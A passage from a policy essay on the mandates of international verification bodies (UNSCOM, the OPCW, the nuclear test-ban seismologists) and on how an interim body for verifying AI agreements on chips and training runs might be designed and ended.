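In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used this eavesdropping for its own purposes. Unnamed advisers to the UN Secretary-General believed that UNSCOM had helped Washington gather intelligence for undermining the Iraqi government. American officials acknowledged the eavesdropping but said it was meant to help the inspectors find weapons. In March The Washington Post reported that American technicians, without telling UNSCOM, had built hidden antennas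 into its remote cameras to intercept military communications. UNSCOM's chairman denied having approved any spying for a government.

Defenders of the arrangement could fairly reply that inspectors facing organised deception need intelligence that only governments have. Iraq had also obstructed inspections for years before anyone published these claims. But the timing was very damaging. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes whose targets included the security units that UNSCOM had studied. Iraq refused to let the inspectors back, and the reports strengthened the case of Russia, China and others for abolishing UNSCOM. Inspections did not resume until late 2002.

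The Security Council responded by changing who employed the inspectors. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, used inspectors who were UN employees, paid from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Its head insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. These changes addressed limits that UNSCOM had lacked, on who paid its staff and where its information went. The list of tasks hardly changed, and a narrower one would not have helped much, because UNSCOM's mandate had never authorised spying for a member state.

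### Naming the attackers in Syria

The OPCW's members widened its mandate by open vote in June 2018, giving its staff the job of assigning blame after Russian vetoes had closed the joint Syria mechanism. Britain and 30 other countries proposed the change. It passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, after members defeated five amendments, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

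OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria where OPCW fact-finders had established that use was at least likely and the joint mechanism had not already reported. Elsewhere, a state investigating an attack on its own territory could ask for the same help. The decision has no end date. Ending the work would require a two-thirds vote, so if the 106 governments that voted for or against the decision voted again, 36 of them could keep the work going.

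The legal dispute was over whether the vote interpreted the Chemical Weapons Convention or changed it. Supporters relied on an article that lets the members' conference decide any matter within the convention's scope. They also cited a rule that inspectors investigating alleged use must report anything they find that might help identify a weapon's origin. Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) records the British government's argument that the decision filled the gap left by the vetoes.

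Russia and its allies answered that nothing in the convention allows staff to assign blame, and that only the Security Council can deal with the consequences of an accusation. They argued that members needed to amend the convention, which requires a majority of all members and no vote against, so Russia could have blocked the change. The supporters' reading seems defensible, since a duty to report evidence about a weapon's origin comes close to a duty to report who used it. But the losing states understandably felt that the others had bypassed a veto. The 82 supporters cast 77% of the votes but made up only about 42% of the membership.

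The dispute quickly spread to the budget, which members had usually agreed by consensus. In November 2018 Russia and China proposed reviewing the new role before it could begin, which Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) describes as an attempt at obstruction. Members rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30 and voted 99 to 27 for a budget that funded the investigators. Later budgets also went to a vote. The review conference that followed ended without an agreed document, partly because of disputes over attribution (Sanders-Zakre, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, 2018).

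Between 2020 and 2023 the new team held the Syrian air force responsible for five attacks, including the one that killed dozens of people in Douma in 2018. In 2024 it attributed another attack to Islamic State. Syria refused to deal with the team, which had no access to the sites and had to rely on interviews, samples, satellite images and other evidence. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. Russia rejected the findings, but both it and Syria stayed in the convention. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited OPCW inspectors in.

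The OPCW's members thus stopped routinely deciding by consensus, and Russia lost much of whatever trust it still had in the organisation, but the OPCW kept its funding and the support of most members. A body that needed Russia's vote to renew its mandate would probably not have survived the same decision.

### Why bodies expand

Economists and political scientists often explain such growth with principal-agent theory. A principal delegates work to an agent who has more time or skill, and the agent learns things the principal does not know. If their interests differ, the agent can use that knowledge to do less than it promised or to pursue its own goals. Principals respond with narrower instructions, reporting duties, audits and control over appointments. In an international body, the staff have many principals, its members. When the members disagree, the staff can move some distance from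 the mandate before a large enough majority forms to correct them.

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore offer a different account in *Rules for the World* (2004). In their view, an international body is a bureaucracy whose authority comes from its expertise and its reputation for impartiality. Staff define problems in the terms they were trained in and see their own organisation as part of the solution. They can expand its work in good faith, without seeking bigger budgets. One of their cases is the UN refugee agency, which began work in 1951 with a three-year term and a mandate centred on people displaced by earlier events, mostly in Europe. Its officials began offering "good offices" to refugees whom the mandate did not cover, and governments accepted this. The General Assembly kept renewing the agency, and in 2003 it removed the time limit.

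The two accounts are hard to separate because staff push for a wider mandate in both, and the clearer difference is in how they do it. If staff are exploiting what members cannot see, they would probably expand their work quietly, and members would probably resist when they found out. If staff sincerely believe that the new work is part of their job, they would probably advertise it.

| Added work | What states or other bodies did | What staff did | Approval |
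|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid reports on North Korea, 2006 | Thanked staff afterwards | Acted under the existing mandate | None in advance |
| Tsunami data, 2005–06 | Held workshops and set limits | Supported workshops and assessed law and cost | Trial, then a permanent decision |
| Fukushima data, 2011 | Two UN-system agencies requested data | Offered the network for a wider role | Recommended at briefings |
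| Intelligence from UNSCOM, 1990s | One member allegedly used the body | Accepted equipment and help | None for national use |
| Blame for chemical attacks, 2018 | Britain and 30 others proposed it | OPCW head had called for attribution | Two-thirds vote |

The Vienna cases fit Barnett and Finnemore's account better. In comments for a UN conference on disaster risk, CTBTO called its network, built to detect nuclear tests, a "global earth observation system" and argued that civil uses maximise members' return on their investment. During the Fukushima crisis, the head of its data centre told journalists that it was well placed for a role in monitoring accidents. The head of the OPCW's secretariat called the lack of attribution a "major gap" shortly before the vote, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018).

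The tsunami, rather than staff enthusiasm, explains the timing. Members had discussed wider uses of the test-ban data for years with little result before it killed more than 200,000 people. Warning aircraft about volcanic ash was already one of the ideas, and the commission's comments for the disaster conference still described it as an emerging possibility. Staff prepared the options, and governments took them up when a disaster made refusal embarrassing, whereas in 2018 governments led from the start.

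Principal-agent theory is more useful for UNSCOM, but only if it is adapted. The theory usually describes agents who escape their principals' control, and UNSCOM's agents may not have done so. If the reports were right, one principal used people and equipment it had lent to UNSCOM to get something the Security Council had never approved. Closer supervision by UNSCOM's members would have been of limited use, because the member best placed to supervise was the one under suspicion. Rules on who employs inspectors and who sees their data address this danger more directly.

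These cases also suggest that the size of an expansion does not reliably predict the harm it does. The Vienna commission moved far from nuclear testing when it took on tsunami warning, but it lost little trust because members debated the change openly and earthquake detection exposed nothing that states wanted to hide. The alleged misuse of UNSCOM did more harm, though it required only a few antennas.

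### What narrowness costs

A body that keeps strictly to its original tasks can lose its value as technology changes. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly over one another's territory and take photographs. It allowed four kinds of sensor and limited the detail of their images, to 30 centimetres for ordinary cameras. Members could add a new kind of sensor only by consensus. Some treaty flights still used film in the 2010s, when commercial satellites sold images of similar sharpness. The United States left in 2020, mainly citing Russian restrictions on flights, but critics in Washington had also argued that the flights revealed little that satellites did not. Smaller members without satellites lost more, because the flights had given them pictures they could trust and share.

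The treaty fixes the number and type of the Vienna commission's stations, and members cannot yet amend it. But the 1996 resolution describes the data centre's work by its purpose and does not prescribe any particular software. In 2025 the members' working group on verification was therefore able to approve a machine-learning program as the new starting point for the centre's analysts, as CTBTO reports. The program proposes likely seismic events, which people still review. Nobody had to reopen the mandate, but staff first had to present their evidence to the members' experts.

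Drafters can copy that division by fixing the purpose and the permitted uses of the data, while letting the methods change with approval. The permitted uses need the most care, because a state that admits inspectors can usually accept better instruments but will want to know in advance who else will see the results.

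## The case for open-ended technical preparation for AI

Most limits on an inspectorate exist because inspectors enter facilities and see things the owners want to hide. Engineers who only build and test verification tools need far less access, and no government has to act on what they find. An open-ended mandate is therefore easier to defend for these engineers than for an inspectorate.

### Why the work would have to start before an agreement

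Most tools that could check an AI agreement without exposing companies' models or data cannot yet withstand a determined state's efforts to defeat them, and some would take years to build. Governments may suddenly become willing to sign an agreement after an accident or an attack, then lose interest before engineers could build the tools from scratch. The work therefore has to start before there is an agreement. Since nobody knows when governments will be willing to sign, any end date would be a guess, and a bad guess could stop the work shortly before they needed it.

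*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the terrorist attacks of September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation. The missile crisis also shows that an agreement can end up narrower when verification is not ready. Less than ten months after the crisis, in August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how to inspect suspicious tremors.

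Experts had worked on that problem in Geneva in 1958, when the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the network would have failed to identify about one in ten of the larger earthquakes, and inspectors would have had to visit those sites. The Soviet Union estimated 20 such cases a year and the United States 100. Governments never built the network, and underground testing continued for more than three decades. Better seismology might have narrowed the dispute, but it would not have removed Soviet fears that inspectors would spy.

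An end date can greatly reduce the chance that the tools are ready when they are needed. Suppose the tools take four years to build, and each year brings a 10% chance of a political opening too short to build them from scratch. If work starts now and continues indefinitely, the chance that the tools are ready for the first opening is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the programme closes after five years and its tools become useless at once, the first opening has to come in the fifth year, and the chance falls to about 7%. The real loss would be smaller, because designs and published results outlast a programme, but trained teams soon disperse.

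If the yearly chance of an opening never changes, five years without one are no reason to stop, because the sixth year is as promising as the first. But a long wait is some evidence that governments are not interested. Suppose the founders think the yearly chance is equally likely to be 15% or 1%, an average of 8%. After ten years without an opening, they should lower that average to about 3.5%. This might justify a smaller budget, but the funders can decide that in a review, once they have the evidence.

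### The seismologists who prepared for twenty years

The best precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which from 1976 to 1996 designed and tested a seismic monitoring system for a nuclear test ban. It grew out of frustration with occasional meetings. Console, an Italian seismologist who belonged to the group, recounts that after one such meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that only a standing group with a clear mandate from governments would produce concrete results. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the group on 22 July 1976.

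The mandate was to specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system, including its stations, data links and processing centres. The diplomats were to decide whether to ban nuclear tests. Experts from 16 countries attended the first session that August. The Soviet Union and Britain were absent but joined by the fourth session.

The group's first mandate ended with a report in March 1978, and its second with another in July 1979. The conference adopted a third on 7 August 1979, in a decision cited in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 9 March 1984 from the Chairman* (1984). The group had held 13 sessions under this mandate according to one progress report (Conference on Disarmament, 1986), and 23 according to a later one (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). Governments let the group work on one mandate for more than a decade, but only after it had completed two short,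 well-defined tasks.

In the 1970s, analysts read the arrival times and sizes of seismic waves off their seismograms and sent them abroad by telex. Full recordings of an event contained far more data, so stations would send them only on request. The group tried out its ideas in three large tests, mainly using natural earthquakes:

- In 1984, stations exchanged the short summaries, mostly over the World Meteorological Organization's network.
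- In 1991, they added full recordings, sent over faster links. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results.
- From January 1995 to February 2000, a single prototype centre in Arlington collected and analysed data continuously. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events.

Formal treaty negotiations began in January 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, a month after the group's last meeting. Seismologists starting from nothing in 1994 would have had less than three years to do what had taken the group nearly two decades. Ringdal (1996), the group's first scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four technologies, largely because of the group's work.

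The Arlington centre continued for three and a half years after the group ended, which gave the test-ban commission time to build its own centre in Vienna. The commission received the software in a series of releases that ended in early 2002. Many of the group's members also joined the commission's staff or its working group on verification.

Console and Ringdal were insiders with reason to stress the group's importance, but the dates support their view that starting early was valuable. The dates do not show that the group brought about the treaty. The group had worked for more than 17 years before negotiations began, and the end of the Cold War explains when they began better than any advance in seismology does.

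### What the group lacked

Governments had little to fear from the Group of Scientific Experts because it could not accuse a state, send inspectors or demand data. It relied on stations that countries already ran or planned, and national institutes supplied most of the money and people. A government that disliked the group could stop sending data. Letting such a group run for too long wastes some travel money and scientists' time, whereas letting an inspectorate do so leaves foreign officials with a right of entry to sensitive sites.

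Seismologists also had free test data from earthquakes, which happen every day and reveal no state secrets. AI engineers have no equivalent source, so to learn whether an instrument can distinguish the training of a new model from other work, they need a real data centre whose owner lets them attach equipment.

Export controls on AI chips may offer a partial substitute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses ways to check where exported chips are, such as measuring how long they take to respond to trusted servers. Using these methods to enforce export rules would also test them for a later international agreement. But China, the main target of American export controls, may well distrust a tool that the United States first used against it.

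### How long the AI tools would take

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how long it would take to design and install dozens of verification tools. They rated a tool's feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical hurdle, "medium" if the tool needed some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year, and "low" if it was politically intractable or technically very difficult.

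| Tool | Purpose | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Record who owns each AI chip and where it is | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Make large training runs impractical while letting models answer users | High | 1–2 years |
| Location checks by signal delay | Estimate where a chip is from its response time | High | 2–4 years |
| Partial re-running | Repeat samples of a declared training run to check the declaration | Medium | 1–5 years |
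| Mutually trusted data centre | Run such checks without leaking secrets to either side | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Secure add-on processor | Monitor or restrict a chip from inside a tamper-proof casing | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Software that blocks training operations | Let chips run models but not train them | Low | 2–15 years |

Scher and Thiergart's time estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Many of the longest estimates are for hardware. After engineers have designed and tested a new chip, producing enough to replace the old ones takes more than another year.

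Scher and Thiergart list six tasks that need an early start. Three are to develop add-on processors, a trusted data centre, and chips that can run models but train them inefficiently. Two more would require governments to track existing chips and the supply chain for new ones. The sixth is to prevent theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Inspectors cannot monitor everyone who uses a model once copies of it have leaked.

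Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for missing technology, so an early agreement could still be checked. But governments that had not prepared would have to accept more intrusive inspections, and some would probably refuse. Preparation could therefore allow a narrower inspection mandate.

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They estimate that new features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, while separate equipment, such as monitors in a data centre's network, might take only several months of focused work. The estimate for separate equipment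 seems optimistic, since they also acknowledge many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of installing network monitors at scale.

Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project with existing tools. At the other extreme, they expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years.

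Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence) and could provide some assurance with little preparation. The other three use security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. A state could probably evade these technical checks until researchers solve several open problems, such as how to prove from network traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared, and how to detect code written to fool a partial re-run.

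Governments could introduce the six layers in stages, starting with whistleblowers and interviews, then adding external devices to existing chips, and relying on built-in features only after secure new chips had replaced the old ones. To speed up the technical work, Baker and colleagues recommend funding from government AI institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the US military's research agency. They also recommend voluntary pilots and red teaming, in which skilled attackers try to defeat a system before anyone relies on it.

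### Designs and pilots in 2026

In 2026 the field began to move from lists of ideas to designs and small trials. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that records an AI cluster's traffic for later checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the available mechanisms by technical feasibility alone, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so it is a better guide to what engineers could build than to what governments would accept.

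Physical inspection remains the most readily available method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would add destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

Researchers disagree about how much existing chips can contribute to verification. Many new AI chips support confidential computing, which lets them process data that other parties to the computation cannot see. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says this is probably enough to start verification. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing versions could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Both views may be right if governments first use the technology for agreements that nobody has much reason to violate.

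Two small companies are building pilot verification systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system for re-running declared work, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers in a government-funded research institute. The servers contain 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total and run real work for the institute's users.

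Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the equipment should support claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they are running. One target is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. The institute controls the red team, which does not show Lucid its test plan in advance. The partners will agree on a publication protocol before testing starts that covers failures as well as successes. The project has 18 months.

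Lucid Computing acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale the system from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, more than 6,000 times as many as in the trial. The equipment also cannot detect what happens on undeclared chips elsewhere. Lucid cites a progress report by Amodo, which found significant advances in algorithms but graded physical security, the secure installation of network taps and the security of the servers that re-run work as "not on track". Red teaming of re-run systems had not started. Most of the delay is therefore in turning methods into systems that a rival government could trust.

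The field is also short of people and test sites. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* identifies a lack of staff and of a shared vision as bottlenecks. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting in May, a good turnout for a young field. However, Scher and Thiergart's "medium" rating allows for up to 200 experts working for a year on a single tool. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free access to a test site in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, but the site has only one cabinet installed and AI chips are not guaranteed.

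### The request of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (statement carried by MLex in *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones.

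Reuters reported more than 1,100 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. The think tank also noted that the letter did not define how pacing would work.

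The letter's central request is for tools, so people who disagree about whether to slow AI down could still support it. Fortune (2026) reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Companies therefore want a neutral way to verify that they are all following the same rules. Large developers may also have a less public-spirited motive, since they could benefit from rules that smaller competitors find expensive to follow.

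The request has some support outside the companies. IFP, a policy research group in Washington, concluded that some preparation is justified despite great uncertainty about the effects of automated AI research, but it called the term "pacing" vague. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists faster development of verification among measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research proved unlikely. It also warns against creating a regulatory system that a few companies could misuse. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of Amodo urges the British government to start by working with existing projects, presumably including his own.

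### Whether AI agents shorten the estimates

The estimates from 2024 and 2025 may already be out of date, because AI agents now do much of the research engineering at leading AI companies. Agents should help most with the software problems on Baker and colleagues' list, such as analysing network traffic, modelling how much power a job should use and writing tests for deceptive code. Researchers can try many solutions to these problems quickly and measure which ones work.

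Hardware is slower to change. According to NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, engineers spend years validating a design before production, and although AI has sped up some steps, several important ones still depend heavily on conventional processors. Factories then have to make the devices, and technicians have to install them. Each government also has to satisfy itself that the other has not hidden a back door in the equipment, and it is unlikely to rely on its rival's AI model to confirm this.

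Suppose a four-year project has two years of software work and two years of manufacturing, installation and mutual inspection. If agents make the software work ten times faster, the project still takes 2.2 years. The older estimates are therefore probably too long for software, but more accurate for tools that need new chips or a jointly built data centre.

Faster engineering with AI agents does not necessarily make it safe to start later. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build tools that resist highly capable AI adversaries, so the same agents could help a state evade the checks. Rapid progress could also bring forward the crisis that makes governments want an agreement. If that crisis comes two years sooner and the tools take two years less to build, the work still has to start on the same date.

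### Objections to open-ended preparation

Tools built for today's data centres may not suit later ones. For example, limiting the speed of links between groups of chips can prevent training while still allowing the chips to answer users, but only as long as training needs much faster connections. Advances in distributed training could remove that difference. Seismologists preparing to verify a nuclear test ban had an easier task, because underground explosions produced much the same seismic signals in 1996 as in 1976.

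A fixed end date would make obsolescence worse, because the programme would leave behind tools suited to the year it closed. The Group of Scientific Experts could keep replacing its methods because its work continued. It went from telex summaries in the 1970s to 3.1 megabytes of data a day in 1991, and Console puts today's figure at 36 gigabytes. The risk of obsolescence is a better argument for choosing adaptable projects than for setting an end date. For example, Lucid expects its data formats and red-team methods to be useful even for agreements that need different equipment.

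Governments can also fund research to avoid making a decision. The Group of Scientific Experts was partly a substitute for agreement, since it gave states that could not agree on a test ban something to do together. While the group was working, opponents of a ban could argue that the science was not ready. Negotiations would probably not have started sooner without it, because the nuclear powers had their own reasons to keep testing, but nobody can be sure. For AI, if researchers regularly publish which agreements states could verify now, as Harack and colleagues have done, a government could hardly blame unfinished tools for its refusal to sign one of them.

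Programmes without an end date may also acquire defenders and become hard to close. The people who know most about AI verification are often those who build it. Amodo runs a pilot, grades the field's progress and argues for public funding, so its finding that important work is behind schedule also supports giving money to companies like Amodo. The grades may be accurate, but funders need evidence from someone with less at stake. Lucid's arrangement with the research institute partly meets this need, although the institute is still a partner in the project.

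Entrenchment is less dangerous when several teams do the research. A funder can end one team's grant and give the money to another without stopping the research, whereas closing the only inspectorate ends inspections. Governments can therefore commit to the field indefinitely while keeping each grant short.

The tools could also do harm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that someone could misuse verification methods and that published research could guide evaders. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. An end date does little to reduce these serious risks, because closing a programme does not withdraw the designs it has already published. Funders have more influence when they decide which tools to support and what researchers may publish.

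The argument that deadlines focus effort is largely right, but deadlines can apply to individual tasks instead of the whole programme. The Group of Scientific Experts had to report at the end of each of its first two mandates, and its large tests required many countries to have their stations and links working at the same time. Lucid's 18-month limit works similarly. If the trial fails or runs late, its funders can stop paying for it without ending other verification work.

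### Where research becomes inspection

The case for open-ended preparation depends on researchers having little power, and a project can gain power gradually. The Arlington data centre began as an experiment, but it was still running in May 1998, when it recorded nuclear explosions in both India and Pakistan. By then it was doing some of the work of a permanent monitoring centre. This was acceptable because countries had volunteered their stations and the centre could not accuse anyone.

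An AI pilot could turn from research into inspection in a more sensitive setting. A monitoring device on a volunteer's cluster is a research instrument, but it becomes part of an inspection if the owner is not allowed to remove it, if it sends data to a rival government, or if a suspicious reading can lead to penalties. None of these changes requires new technology, so a review of technical progress alone could miss them. Lucid's equipment already runs alongside real work, but the operator has agreed to host it, and the system does not keep full copies of network traffic.

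The time needed to develop a tool justifies keeping engineers at work, but not giving anyone permanent access to a data centre. The hardest case is the mutually trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart estimate could take up to six years to develop, so engineers would have to start early. But once governments used it to check each other's training runs, it would handle secrets from both sides, and it would be just as sensitive if it were called a research facility.

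## Combining the devices in an interim AI verification body

An interim AI verification body would probably spend several years building tools before using some of them in data centres. Its founders could let the research continue indefinitely but make the inspection powers expire, though existing proposals offer little guidance on how to write such rules. Most focus on the restrictions, and Finke observes that the mechanism for weakening or ending them "has received little attention".

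### Finke's criteria for ending an AI agreement

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power developers may use to train an AI system. Signatories relax the agreement by raising the cap, and raising it far enough effectively ends the agreement.

Finke uses four criteria to compare conditions for deciding when to do this. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how easily the signatories can tell whether the condition holds. Sovereignty is whether the condition leaves a state a plausible way out when its view of the risks changes. Precedent is whether earlier agreements used the condition successfully. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

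| Condition for relaxing or ending the agreement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A shared international AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
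| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions left for later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one author's judgement and are not entirely consistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the discussion but as medium in the table. Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy, and experts do not agree on how to measure that progress.

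Finke therefore leaves a new organisation to write the conditions during the agreement's five-year term. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke also suggests letting a named subset of signatories approve them if unanimity looks too unlikely.

The recommendation leaves unclear what happens if the signatories agree on neither the conditions nor the optional two-year extension. Presumably the agreement ends, since an extension needs their consent. Founders should specify the outcome, because a similar omission in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) caused a dispute. In *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, Graham, an American arms control lawyer, writes that some developing countries asserted that the treaty would expire automatically in 1995. Graham used the treaty's text and negotiating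 history to argue against them.

If developers used the last months before expiry to prepare for expansion, the signatories might have to restrict these preparations too, which Finke warns would make the agreement harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know when to press governments not to renew the agreement. One partial remedy is to let inspections continue for some months after the cap ends, so that governments can at least see how fast their rivals are expanding.

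### Four months to leave

Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a system at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre was 12 months, but one company had completed a large facility in about four. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready.

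A four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, so most of them require longer notice. The scenario also covers only the needs of the state that is leaving. If a signatory left to gain an advantage, the others would have four months to decide how to respond.

Some of Finke's treaty histories contain errors. Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty text quoted in a working paper for the 2015 NPT Review Conference requires three. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A four-month notice period is therefore slightly longer than either treaty's. Finke also dates New START's extension to a month before the treaty was due to expire, but the extension took effect two days before.

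The error about the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of five powers' fleets, matters more. Finke gives the treaty a minimum term of about 14 years but then says Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period. The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936 and required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest possible date.

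Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up, partly because of the naval treaty's "relative success". But one state's notice ended that treaty for all five powers, so it is a better precedent for a fixed first term after which any party can end the agreement.

### Two drafts from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's full draft agreement, which has no end date. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that tracks chips and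 checks how their owners use them.

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need years of success in making AI systems follow human intentions, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and the spread of the technology, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The draft does not specify who would certify that these conditions hold, but in practice it would be the United States and China, because only the council can amend the agreement.

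An earlier treaty text, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, *Everyone Dies*, spread these powers more widely.

| Question | Earlier treaty text | Draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change technical definitions? | Secretariat, with a majority of the executive council | Technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes the change |
| Who can amend the main text? | All parties, and any one can block | Executive council by consensus |
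| How often must parties hold a review? | Every three years | Every three years |

Under the earlier text, a single small country could have blocked an amendment that everyone else considered urgent. The later draft is faster, but other countries would have to accept amendments they could not vote on, and could only send recommendations to the council. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council keeps authority over the agreement and the technical body updates the thresholds.

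The 2025 draft also includes a sunset clause for emergency changes. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can immediately change the computing limits, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The time limit restrains mandate creep, but it also lets a state that benefits from a loophole reopen it by withholding approval. The draft does not expressly forbid the head from issuing the same change again after it lapses.

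Both powers would have to approve any inspection of a suspected secret site, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each government to rely heavily on its own intelligence services instead. The technical body would give both governments all the information it received, unfiltered. This is hard to reconcile with another clause, under which inspectors of suspected sites pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. It also goes against a lesson from Iraq, where UN inspectors were accused of spying and their successors insisted that intelligence should flow only to the inspectors.

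A state could leave MIRI's agreement after 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The other parties could still attack its facilities if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms are meant to stop a departing state from racing anyone. Finke's notice period is short for a different reason, which is to let a departing state race an outsider. Before setting a notice period, founders would have to decide whether they worried more about outsiders racing or about members leaving to race.

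### How quickly technical rules go out of date

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that each round of change in AI takes 6 to 24 months. At that pace, a three-year review cycle would span 1.5 to 6 rounds, and a five-year cycle would span up to 10.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering systems of equal ability.

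| Time since the last revision | Fall in computing needed | Limit equivalent to 16 H100s at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 13 chips |
| 1 year | 3 times | 5 chips |
| 3 years | 27 times | 0.6 of a chip |
| 5 years | 243 times | 0.07 of a chip |

By the first three-year review, inspectors would need to monitor single-chip machines. MIRI proposes restrictions on research partly to slow this trend, but it is far from clear that inspectors could enforce them.

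*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two other proposals, both with more frequent reviews. Under one, governments would reconsider the computing threshold at least once a year; the other favours revisions as often as every couple of months. Diplomats could hardly renegotiate an inspectorate's powers that often, but technical staff could update a threshold every few months under a formula that governments had approved in advance. A conference every three years would then consider the mandate itself.

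### Events that could trigger a review

Some events could oblige members to meet before the next scheduled review. A trigger needs weaker evidence than a penalty or a ban does, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary meeting.

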